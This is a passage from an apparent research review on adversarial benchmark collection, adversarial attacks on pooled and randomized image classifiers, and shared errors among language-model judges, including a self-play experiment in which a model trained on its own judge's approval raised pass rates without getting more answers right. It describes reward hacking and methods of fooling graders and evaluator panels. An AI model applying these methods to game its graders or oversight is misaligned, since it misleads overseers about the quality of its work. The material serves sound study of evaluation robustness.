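With a positive ε, mistakes can overlap, but not by much. Suppose D₀ and D are the same. The first classifier, h₀, errs on at most ε of all cases. The second, h₁, errs on at most ε of a mixture in which half the weight is on h₀'s mistakes. Even if all of its errors fell in that half, it would get at most 2ε of those cases wrong. Both classifiers therefore fail together on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all cases. By the same reasoning, h₂ errs on at most 3ε of each part of its mixture, so it shares at most ε × 3ε = 3ε² with h₀. It shares at most 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² with h₁, because h₁ may err on up to 2ε of all cases. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two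 classifiers are wrong, so its error is at most

2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

This bound is usually written as O(ε²), which omits the factor of 11. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 11%, slightly worse than the 10% guaranteed for the first classifier alone. It improves on the first classifier's guarantee only when ε is below 1/11, or about 9%. At ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.11%, about a ninth of the first classifier's 1%. If D₀ differs from D, the bound grows by 8ε times a measure of their difference.

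### Why further rounds need not help

Shirali and colleagues also prove that no number of further rounds can guarantee an error below ε²/8, regardless of how the organizers weight the data or the votes. Their proof constructs a sequence of classifiers that follows all the rules but never improves.

With ε = 0.1, the construction uses 800 equally likely cases. Each of the first 20 classifiers gets 20 cases wrong. One of these cases is the same for every classifier, and the other 19 are different each time. The annotators return all 20, but the shared case makes up only 5% of that sample. The next classifier is allowed to get 10% of its training data wrong, so it can correct the other 19 mistakes and still miss the shared one.

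After 20 rounds, the sample of any one classifier's mistakes makes up less than 5% of the mixture. The 21st classifier can then be a copy of the first. It repeats all of the first classifier's mistakes and misses the shared case in every other classifier's sample, for an error of 9.4% on the current data. In the theorem, forgetting means that the old examples are still in the dataset but are so diluted that a model can fail all of them and stay within its error allowance. Every classifier in the sequence misses the shared case, so every vote does too, and the vote's error stays at 1/800, or 0.125%.

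The construction proves that a benchmark can stall, but not that real ones usually do. To test this, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and on 50,000 examples from SNLI. They kept only the examples that a base model classified correctly, which ensured that a perfect classifier existed. Across 100 simulated sequences on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the error of the majority vote levelled off above zero. Sequences whose early errors overlapped as the construction predicts tended to end with higher error, with correlations of 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on SNLI. The simulations are evidence that stalling occurs naturally, but the networks had only 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, so large models may not stall at the same point.

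A hierarchical design gives a better guarantee but takes nine rounds of model building. It runs three path benchmarks in sequence, each with three classifiers that vote. The second path starts from a mixture of D₀ and the mistakes of the first path's vote, and the third also includes the mistakes of the second path's vote. A final vote combines the three results. The first path's vote errs on at most 11ε² of cases, and the second path's vote errs on at most 9ε of those, so both err on at most 99ε³ of cases. Adding the bounds for the other two pairs of paths gives a total of 543ε³.

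Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the error is ε³/2, so the design can't guarantee better than order ε³. This is weaker than the ε⁴ one might expect, given that one layer turned ε into ε². The table compares the bounds when D₀ and D are the same.

| Design | ε = 10% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier, guaranteed error at most ε | 10% | 1% |
| Path with three rounds, guaranteed error at most 11ε² | 11% | 0.11% |
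| Path with any number of rounds, worst case at least ε²/8 | 0.125% | 0.00125% |
| Hierarchical, guaranteed error at most 543ε³ | 54% | 0.054% |
| Hierarchical, worst case at least ε³/2 | 0.05% | 0.00005% |

At 10%, neither upper bound guarantees anything useful. The hierarchical bound is tighter than the path bound only when ε is below about 2%. These figures come from a proof, and actual errors could be much lower than the upper bounds.

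### Label noise

All of this assumes that every case has a right answer, but many language questions don't have one. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does.

A procedure that collects a model's failures also collects such cases, because no model can reliably get them right. Suppose 20% of all cases have random labels and ε is 10%. The classifier gets half of the random cases wrong, which is 10% of all cases. Its mistakes on the rest amount to at most another 10%, so at least half of the failures that annotators return are noise. When the organizers mix these failures equally with the original data, the share of noise rises from 20% to at least 35%. Shirali and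 colleagues prove that if the share of noise exceeds ε, noise can remain a large share of the dataset for many rounds. The problem is worse with better models, because a smaller share of their failures are real mistakes.

Having other people check the examples is meant to prevent this. In Adversarial NLI, 38% of the examples that had apparently fooled the model failed the check in the first round, and about 51% failed in the second and third rounds. The check removes errors and clear disagreements, but not ambiguous examples that the checkers happen to read in the same way.

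### Twenty rounds with and without a model

Three rounds are too few to show whether real benchmarks stall. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds on a smaller task. In each round, three groups of crowd workers each wrote 550 statements about the same ten passages. One group wrote without a model, the second tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. After separate workers checked the labels, about 7,000 to 7,700 statements per group remained.

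Eight researchers wrote a new test set of 1,000 statements about the same passages. They didn't use a model to select the statements, so its design didn't favour the adversarial groups. People scored 93.2% on it.

For the first four rounds, ordinary data produced the most accurate classifier. Improvement from ordinary data then slowed, and by round 20 the data collected against the updated model produced a better classifier. A RoBERTa model trained on that data reached 84.4% accuracy, making 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary data, and it also beat one trained on data collected against the unchanging model. Workers fooled the updated model less often over time, while their success rate against the unchanging model stayed about the same.

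The new examples might have suited only RoBERTa, so Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same three datasets. It scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with examples written to fool an unchanging model, and 85.8% with examples written to fool an updated one. The datasets ranked in the same order as with RoBERTa, but the differences were smaller. Trying to fool a model added 1.5 points, and updating that model added another 1.2.

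The improvement after round four doesn't contradict Shirali and colleagues' theorem, which describes a worst case with unlimited data in each round. Wallace's rounds were small, so later ones could help just by supplying examples the model still lacked. The adversarial examples were also more varied and contained fewer shortcuts. In this two-label version of the task, a model that saw only the statements scored 69.7% on data collected against the updated model and 75.4% on ordinary data.

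However, the gains on the ten passages did not detectably carry over to two outside NLI test sets. After twenty rounds, all three groups' final models performed about as well on those sets as one another and as the model they had started from.

### Do difficult examples crowd out ordinary ones?

Bowman and Dahl argue that selecting examples a model fails is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. If the target model already handles part of the task well, examples of that part disappear from the test, even though a competent system needs the skill. They add that the method can reward models that are "different without being better". Suppose two equally good models each get 10% of questions wrong, independently of each other. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%.

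Something like this happened in Adversarial NLI. When both models had trained on the first two rounds, BERT beat RoBERTa by 33.4% to 20.4% on the third round's test set, although RoBERTa led by 91% to 86% on the ordinary dataset MNLI. The order reversed because the third-round test set consisted of RoBERTa's failures. An older example is SWAG, a 2018 dataset built by using models to select difficult examples. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) recounts that most models did poorly on SWAG when it came out, but it was effectively solved soon after BERT appeared.

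The best test of how this selection affects training data is *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, by Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021). They randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions. All three groups saw the same passages and received the same base pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled the model. Because the assignment was random, differences between the datasets must come from the method and not from who chose it. They then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each condition.

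Training on adversarial questions, which are written to fool a model, improved scores on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled BERT gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time on a test designed to fool RoBERTa, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. But across 12 outside datasets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better, and for BERT it was significantly better on nine of them. On the biomedical dataset BioASQ, BERT scored 35.1% after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it. Training on a random sample of all the adversarial questions, including those that had failed to fool it, gave 30.3%, so keeping only the successful ones lowered the score further.

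One possible reason is that workers trying to fool BERT seem to have learned that it was good with dates and people. The ordinary questions in one sample included 148 that began with "when", but the successful adversarial ones included only 50. Bowman and Dahl had predicted this loss of coverage. The main exception among the outside datasets was DROP, where adversarial training often helped. DROP is heavy on numerical reasoning, and its own creators selected questions that models failed.

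Kiela and colleagues concede that unnatural data is a risk. They propose combining adversarial with ordinary data in training and testing, and continuing to test on all earlier rounds. Kaushik and colleagues' results partly support this approach. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, RoBERTa scored 43.3% after training on the random sample of adversarial questions and 47.0% after training on ordinary ones. When the researchers added 23,100 existing examples to each training set, the scores rose to 46.7% and 48.0%, shrinking the gap from 3.7 points to 1.3. Mixing helped much less with the questions selected for success, after which RoBERTa still scored only 38.8%.

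To make the examples less dependent on the target model, Kiela and colleagues recommend using several models with different architectures, and began doing so in the fourth round of NLI. They admit that this can't account for models that don't exist yet. Bowman and Dahl would keep ordinary test sets for routine use and add occasional contests in which people try to defeat each of several systems. Measuring how hard each system is to defeat tests each model on its own weaknesses, which removes the unfair advantage in the BERT and RoBERTa comparison.

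### Refreshes written by models

The scores in these experiments are out of date, since the targets were classifiers from 2018 to 2020 with a few hundred million parameters. In 2021, Kiela and colleagues could still cite GPT-3's near-random results on Adversarial NLI as evidence that models had far to go. Using people to write and check the examples was also expensive. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI, and each example that fools the model costs more as models improve. Outside groups, including teams at Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, had set up their own tasks on the platform by the time of *Dynatask* (2022). More recent work often uses language models to write the examples, check them, or both.

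*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) automates the loop for NLI. The system builds a pool of validated examples that the current model gets wrong, groups them into recurring types of failure, and learns which types are most useful for retraining. This addresses part of Bowman and Dahl's complaint, because the system should drop strange examples that fool the model but don't help in retraining. The system can't restore ordinary examples that never entered the pool.

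In *AdversaBench* (2026), one language model rewrites a prompt until the target model fails, for up to five attempts. Three other models judge the response, and if they disagree, a further model decides. One prompt asked for both a three-sentence summary and a detailed explanation, and the target exceeded the length limit. Two judges marked this as a failure, the third let it pass, and the final judge agreed with the majority.

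Automated checking brings back the problem of shared error. The dataset misses a real failure if all three judges wrongly accept a response, and it gains a false one if they all reject a correct response. These false failures are label noise, which accumulates from round to round. *AdversaBench* guards against shared error with a reference answer for each of its 45 starting prompts, written before any judge runs.

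*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) also uses language models to write and judge test items, which it adapts to the model under test. It acknowledges that repeated trials reduce random noise but don't remove systematic biases in the writer or the judge. The range of items depends on fixed lists of requests and skills, so a weakness outside those lists can survive any number of refreshes.

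## Adversarial examples against randomized, pooled and retrained classifiers

The people who wrote examples for Adversarial NLI got at most ten tries at fooling the model each time. With image classifiers, an algorithm can search for examples, and researchers have run such searches for more than a decade on classifiers that stay fixed, change at random, vote in groups or retrain between attacks. The classifier is the evaluator, because it scores each possible label for an image, and the attacker is the optimizer. An adversarial example is an image that the classifier gets wrong after the attacker has altered it too slightly to change how people would label it. Every success is an exploit because the image's true label hasn't changed.

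Tiny alterations can have large effects because they add up. An image in the CIFAR-10 dataset consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose each number is between 0 and 1, and a classifier's score is a weighted sum of them in which every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by 0.03 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.02, but matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight moves it by 0.92. Attackers usually choose the direction of each change using the gradient, which measures how the classifier's output responds to a small change in each number.

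### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the contest between attacker and classifier as a single problem:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its true label and θ is the classifier's parameters. The loss L is large when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. S is the set of alterations the attacker may make, for example changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The inner maximum represents the attack, a search for the alteration δ in S that gives the highest loss on the image. The outer minimum represents the defence, a choice of parameters that keeps the average loss low even when every image gets its worst alteration.

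Adversarial training solves this approximately. For each batch of images, it attacks the current classifier and then trains the classifier on the altered images with their true labels. This refreshes the training material at every step instead of every few months, and developers can apply the same idea to reward models. For the weighted sum above, the worst alteration always moves the sum toward the wrong label by 0.03 times the total size of the weights, so training against it discourages the classifier from relying on thousands of faint cues.

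Nobody can compute the worst alteration exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching similar losses. Their result suggests that gradient-based searches seldom miss a much stronger attack, although it can't rule one out.

### One perturbation for most images

Attackers normally compute a separate alteration, or perturbation, for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that works on almost any image. For each of six networks, they computed one from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labels, and changed no pixel value by more than 10. When added to 50,000 other photographs, these perturbations changed the predicted label for 78% to 94% of the images, depending on the network. In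 a related test on one network, a universal perturbation changed 85% of the labels, while random noise of the same overall size changed 10%.

Such a perturbation resembles the policy that answered "Solution" to every question, since it works whatever the input. A perturbation that works on most images may still not work on most evaluators, though. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made each perturbation using only one network and then tried it on five others, where it changed 39% to 74% of the labels, so much of the effect carried over.

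They attribute the effect to regularities in the classifiers' decision boundaries. For each image, they found the shortest route across the boundary to another label, and these routes lay mostly within a small set of directions. A random perturbation drawn from the 100 most important directions fooled the network on 38% of new images.

### Attacks on several networks at once

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested whether optimizing against a pool makes exploits more universal. They used five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They optimized alterations to the photographs against either one network or four at once, then tested the altered photographs on a network they had left out.

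When any wrong label counted as a success, attacks built on one network left another with 5% to 39% accuracy. Attacks built on four networks left the fifth with at most 6% accuracy, even though their alterations were smaller. Producing a particular wrong label, such as "window screen" for a photograph of a viaduct, was much harder. Attacks built on one network succeeded on another at most 4% of the time, while attacks built on four succeeded 11% to 46% of the time. The four-network attacks used larger alterations in this test, but larger alterations hadn't helped the single-network attacks transfer.

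The wide range probably reflects how closely the networks were related. Three of the five were versions of one architecture, ResNet, so when one of them was left out, the other two remained in the pool. The chosen label then appeared 38% to 46% of the time, compared with 24% on VGG-16 and 11% on GoogLeNet, neither of which had a related network in the pool. The attacks also worked on Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data were unknown to the attackers. There, 76% of the images built on four networks produced labels unrelated to the true one, compared with 57% of those built on VGG-16 alone.

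A simple diversity check, such as comparing the five networks' gradients, would have missed this risk. The gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions, but the boundaries around the correct label lined up closely in the example that Liu and colleagues plotted.

### Averaging over random changes

Some defences randomize the classifier so that the attacker never knows exactly which version it will face. One randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. Its designers attacked it with images optimized for a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, and accuracy was still 32.8%. They considered an attack on many more patterns computationally impossible.

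Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, defeated a randomized classifier by sampling its random patterns throughout the search for an adversarial image and optimizing the average result. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the image fooled the classifier on all ten random draws. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) had introduced this averaging technique to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints.

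This comes close to directly demonstrating the universal-exploit hypothesis. The attack on a small, fixed set of patterns had overfitted to that set. Sampling from the full range of patterns prevented this, and the search found alterations that worked on practically all of them. However, every pattern fed the same network, so these "evaluators" had far more in common than separately trained graders would.

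Another defence switches off neurons at random. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took a single search step based on one random draw. When Athalye and colleagues used many steps and averaged ten draws at each, the defence's accuracy also fell to 0%.

The attacks on pools and on randomized classifiers both optimize an average. Liu and colleagues maximized the average probability that the pooled networks assigned to the chosen wrong label, while Athalye and colleagues averaged over one classifier's random changes. A policy faces the same kind of average when a developer draws graders at random, and seeing one draw at a time only makes the search noisier.

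Noise in an attacker's search can protect a classifier for a while. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, treated differences among the gradients of an ensemble's networks as such noise, and reducing it produced images that fooled unseen networks more often. Some of rotation's apparent protection may therefore disappear when the optimizer gets better at averaging out the noise.

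### What adversarial training achieves

Retraining has a better record than randomization. In Mądry and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, the adversarially trained network got 45.8% of images right under the strongest attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 8. An undefended network scores about 0% against attacks of that size. The defended network got at least 64.2% right under attacks transferred from a separately trained copy of it. On MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, a network defended the same way scored 89.3% under the strongest attack.

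Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven only made useful gradients hard to obtain. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. They could not refute the claims made for adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy under attack, or for a closely related method.

Training for robustness, however, reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training. Large networks also performed much better than small ones, some of which predicted the same label for every image.

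Protection is also limited to roughly the alterations used in training. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply on perturbations slightly larger than those it had trained on, although it resisted some perturbations measured differently. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Worst-case accuracy across the attacks was below that of random guessing.

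The attacks used for retraining must also be recomputed as the classifier changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on images altered with a pool of ten precomputed universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation against the retrained network. Universal perturbations fooled 93.7% of images before retraining and 76.2% after. After a second round with ten new perturbations the figure was 80.0%, and further rounds brought no improvement over the first. This looks like the stalling that Shirali and colleagues proved possible for refreshed datasets. Comparing these results with Mądry and colleagues' isn't a controlled test of the two methods, because the networks, images and amounts of training all differed.

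### Rotating the source of the attacks

A classifier can also game adversarial training, where it is the optimizer and the attack is the evaluator. Developers may generate each altered image with a single search step to save computing time. The classifier can then lower its training loss without becoming robust, by making that step point in a useless direction.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that an Inception v3 network trained on a single-step attack resisted that attack better than variations of it, and they compared this to reward hacking. The network's error rate was 26.6% on the attack used in training. It rose to 36.3% on images made using a different network, although an attack on the network itself should be stronger. Adding a small random change to the image before the single step raised the error rate to 64.8%.

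Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, is a form of rotation. For each batch, the method randomly picks either the current classifier or one of two or three other networks to generate the altered images. Because those other networks never change, training the classifier can't weaken attacks made on them. The table gives error rates on unaltered images and under the most successful attack transferred from networks outside the pool.

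| Network and training | Error on unaltered images | Worst error under transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step attacks on itself | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, rotation with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, rotation with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 44.4% |
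| Inception ResNet v2, single-step attacks on itself | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, rotation with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 27.0% |

Rotation improved performance against attacks from sources the classifier had never trained on, which supports the defence. But the third fixed network added very little. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit came from using attacks the classifier couldn't influence, and that their variety added only a marginal benefit. For a developer with a gameable grader, this suggests that having an evaluator outside the policy's control matters more than having many evaluators.

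The rotated Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition. It remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks by anyone with direct access to it. Attacks transferred from other networks also soon improved. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), images built on four pooled networks fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports success rates of 87% to 91% for pooled attacks on three networks trained with the ensemble method. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison with the 2017 error rates, but most of the protection had clearly gone.

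### Pooled classifiers against stronger attacks

Pooling fared worse than adversarial training when attackers tailored their searches to it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 published defences they examined. Three were pools of networks, chosen because they seemed to be the strongest defences of that kind.

| Pooled defence on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the new attack |
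|---|---|---|
| Each network learns a different yes/no grouping of the labels | 57% | under 5% |
| Training rewards the networks for differing over wrong labels | 48.4% | 0% |
| Majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision | 13.5% | 1.5% |

The first two rows each compare attacks with the same limit on pixel changes. In the third row, the new attack was stronger even though its limit was less than a third of the original's.

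The second defence used networks that were deliberately made diverse, and it seemed to work. But most of its apparent robustness arose because the attacks in the original tests stopped too early, after only ten steps. Larger steps and a longer search reduced accuracy from 48% to 10%, and repeated attempts with another search method reduced it to zero.

The majority vote failed even against an attack that wasn't ideal for it. An attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks, but Tramèr and colleagues first tried optimizing the average of all three because it was simple, and that was enough. A vote blocks exploits that fool a single member, but these networks shared so many weaknesses that it added little protection.

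### Features that networks share

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that separately trained networks have the same weaknesses because those weaknesses come from real patterns in the data. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number f(x) to each image x. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed alteration to each image. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but a tiny alteration can reverse its prediction.

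Their main experiment tested whether such features are enough to learn from. They altered each training image so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. For example, a picture of a dog with invisible changes might be labelled "cat". To a person, the entire dataset looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on this data and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with correct labels.

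The network scored 63.3% when the new labels were random. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so the visible content of the images trained the network to give wrong answers, yet it still scored 43.7%. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

If different networks learn these patterns from similar data, an alteration that fools one network by reversing them should also fool others. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the apparently mislabelled images, which had been altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. This fits the theory, although five architectures are a small sample.

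Shared features don't explain every adversarial example, though. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and don't teach a new network anything useful, so some exploits are specific to one evaluator. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, so the two may be less distinct than their definitions suggest.

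A simple model shows how pooling would interact with shared features. Suppose each network computes a weighted sum, and its weights are the sum of a shared part and an individual part, all unrelated to one another. Let s be the shared part's fraction of the squared length of the weights. An attacker makes a perturbation of fixed length that moves the average score of J networks as far as possible. Compared with an attack aimed at one network alone, the effect is

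√(s + (1 − s)/J) on each network in the pool

s / √(s + (1 − s)/J) on a network outside it

With s = 0.2, an attack on one network has its full effect on that network and 20% of that effect on a network outside the pool. An attack on a pool of four has 63% of the full effect on each member and 32% on an outside network. As the pool grows, both figures approach 45%, so pooling makes the attack weaker on members but more universal. If the networks share nothing, the effect on outside networks is zero for any pool size.

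Real networks are more complicated than this model. Liu and colleagues found that different networks had almost unrelated gradients. In this model, that would imply almost no transfer, yet their attacks transferred well. Long searches probably find shared directions that the gradient at the original image doesn't reveal.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Testing is now more standardized. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, evaluates defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models and found most of them more than 10 percentage points less robust than reported, according to *Auto-ART*. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models, published between 2018 and 2024, on the leaderboard for the standard CIFAR-10 test.

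*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarizes work in which adversarial training produces higher accuracy under attack with larger networks and more synthetic training images, but accuracy levels off near 90%. Part of the remaining gap is label noise, because some of the altered images fool people too. Larger language models, by contrast, aren't consistently more robust.

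In a summary of the field, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but still hard to scale to large models, harmful to ordinary accuracy and ineffective against types of attack it was not trained on. One randomized method, randomized smoothing, has a provable guarantee of robustness. It classifies an image by combining the classifier's answers on many noisy copies. The guarantee typically covers only changes even smaller than those people fail to notice, and the method needs a lot of extra computation.

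### How attacking a classifier differs from training a policy

Most of these attackers had the classifier's parameters and could compute which pixel changes would help. A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually gets only a score for each response it produces, and it can't adjust text by a fraction of a word, so its search is much less efficient. But secrecy alone isn't a reliable defence, since attackers with no access to Clarifai's model made images that fooled it.

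A more important difference is that a policy can earn reward by solving the problem, while an attacker can succeed only by fooling the classifier, because the image's true label never changes. A policy also doesn't set out to deceive a known grader. The image experiments are therefore good evidence that universal exploits can exist in a pool of learned evaluators, and that optimizing the pool's average can find them. They can't show how often a policy would find such exploits before it finds better answers.

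In other respects, a policy has more freedom than the attackers did. They could change each pixel by only a few brightness levels, while a policy can write anything. Most of them also started over with each image, but a policy reuses whatever earned reward on earlier questions. The closest counterpart to a habit that a policy learns in training is the universal perturbation, which is found in one search and then applied to every image.

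## Measurements of whether AI graders share the same errors

Separately trained image classifiers share many weaknesses. If language-model graders do too, rotating or pooling them can't do much to prevent gaming. Researchers have checked this by counting how often models make the same mistakes on a fixed set of questions, and by training a policy against one grader and then having other graders score its answers.

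### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used models' answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time. Each question there has three wrong options, so random wrong answers would match a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

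Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than they would by chance. But shared errors are the same problem for a developer who relies on several graders, whatever causes them. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture.

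They then graded the other models against one model's answers. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a formula that corrects for accuracy, since two good models agree on most questions just by being right:

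κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. If two unrelated models each got 80% of four-option questions right, both would be right 64% of the time and both would pick the same wrong option another 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so chance agreement would be 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full version of κ uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

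Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity (κ) and marks. Part of this reflects real ability, but after they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). Across 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with capability.

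### How many votes a panel is worth

The formula for the effective number of graders, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), also works for yes/no errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 natural language inference items, and the majority label from 100 people served as the answer key. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.391, so the nine graders were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent graders. At that correlation, even a much larger panel could not be equivalent to more than 2.6.

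The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge. When Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns, their majority vote was right about 94% of the time. Unanimous agreement was also much weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it would have been from independent judges. The panel was wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items on which it was unanimous, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges.

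Hard items explain little of this shortfall, only 7% in a simulation with three levels of difficulty. Mixing companies didn't help much either. Pairs from different families had an average error correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for pairs from the same family, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering also lowered it, to 1.94.

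Kohli also found a low effective number, 1.99, on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the answer key is fixed. This suggests that shared errors aren't peculiar to inference questions, where people themselves often disagree. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check labels for online shopping data, found about 2.6 effective votes among 21 judge configurations. Family mattered more in that study, with an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The panel still outperformed every one of its members, so pooling can help even when the effective number is low.

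Li, Yu and Li (2026) enlarged the panel to 32 judges in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* and still got only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on three inference datasets. They note that the count depends on what the panel is for. When the aim was to reproduce how people's opinions divide on each item, and not just the majority label, the same 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

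Choosing judges by accuracy alone also makes a panel more redundant. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with judges ranked 15th or lower. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%, and the majority vote became slightly more accurate.

All these studies used answers that were fixed in advance, so they can't show how a panel of graders performs after a policy has been trained to get high scores from one of them.

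### Self-play against one judge

Zhou tested this with Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge, a setup called self-play. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths problems and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then trained it with direct preference optimization, which makes an accepted answer more likely relative to a rejected answer to the same question.

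Rewarding the judge's approval raised the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the judge's leniency hardly changed, so the higher pass rate came from the reward, not the training method. The wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors.

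Zhou then showed the answers to judges that were not used in training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

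A rule requiring three families to agree therefore still passed an average of 65% of the wrong answers across three runs, and 55% in the most favourable run. The rule had already passed 44% before self-play, so much of the shared error was there from the start.

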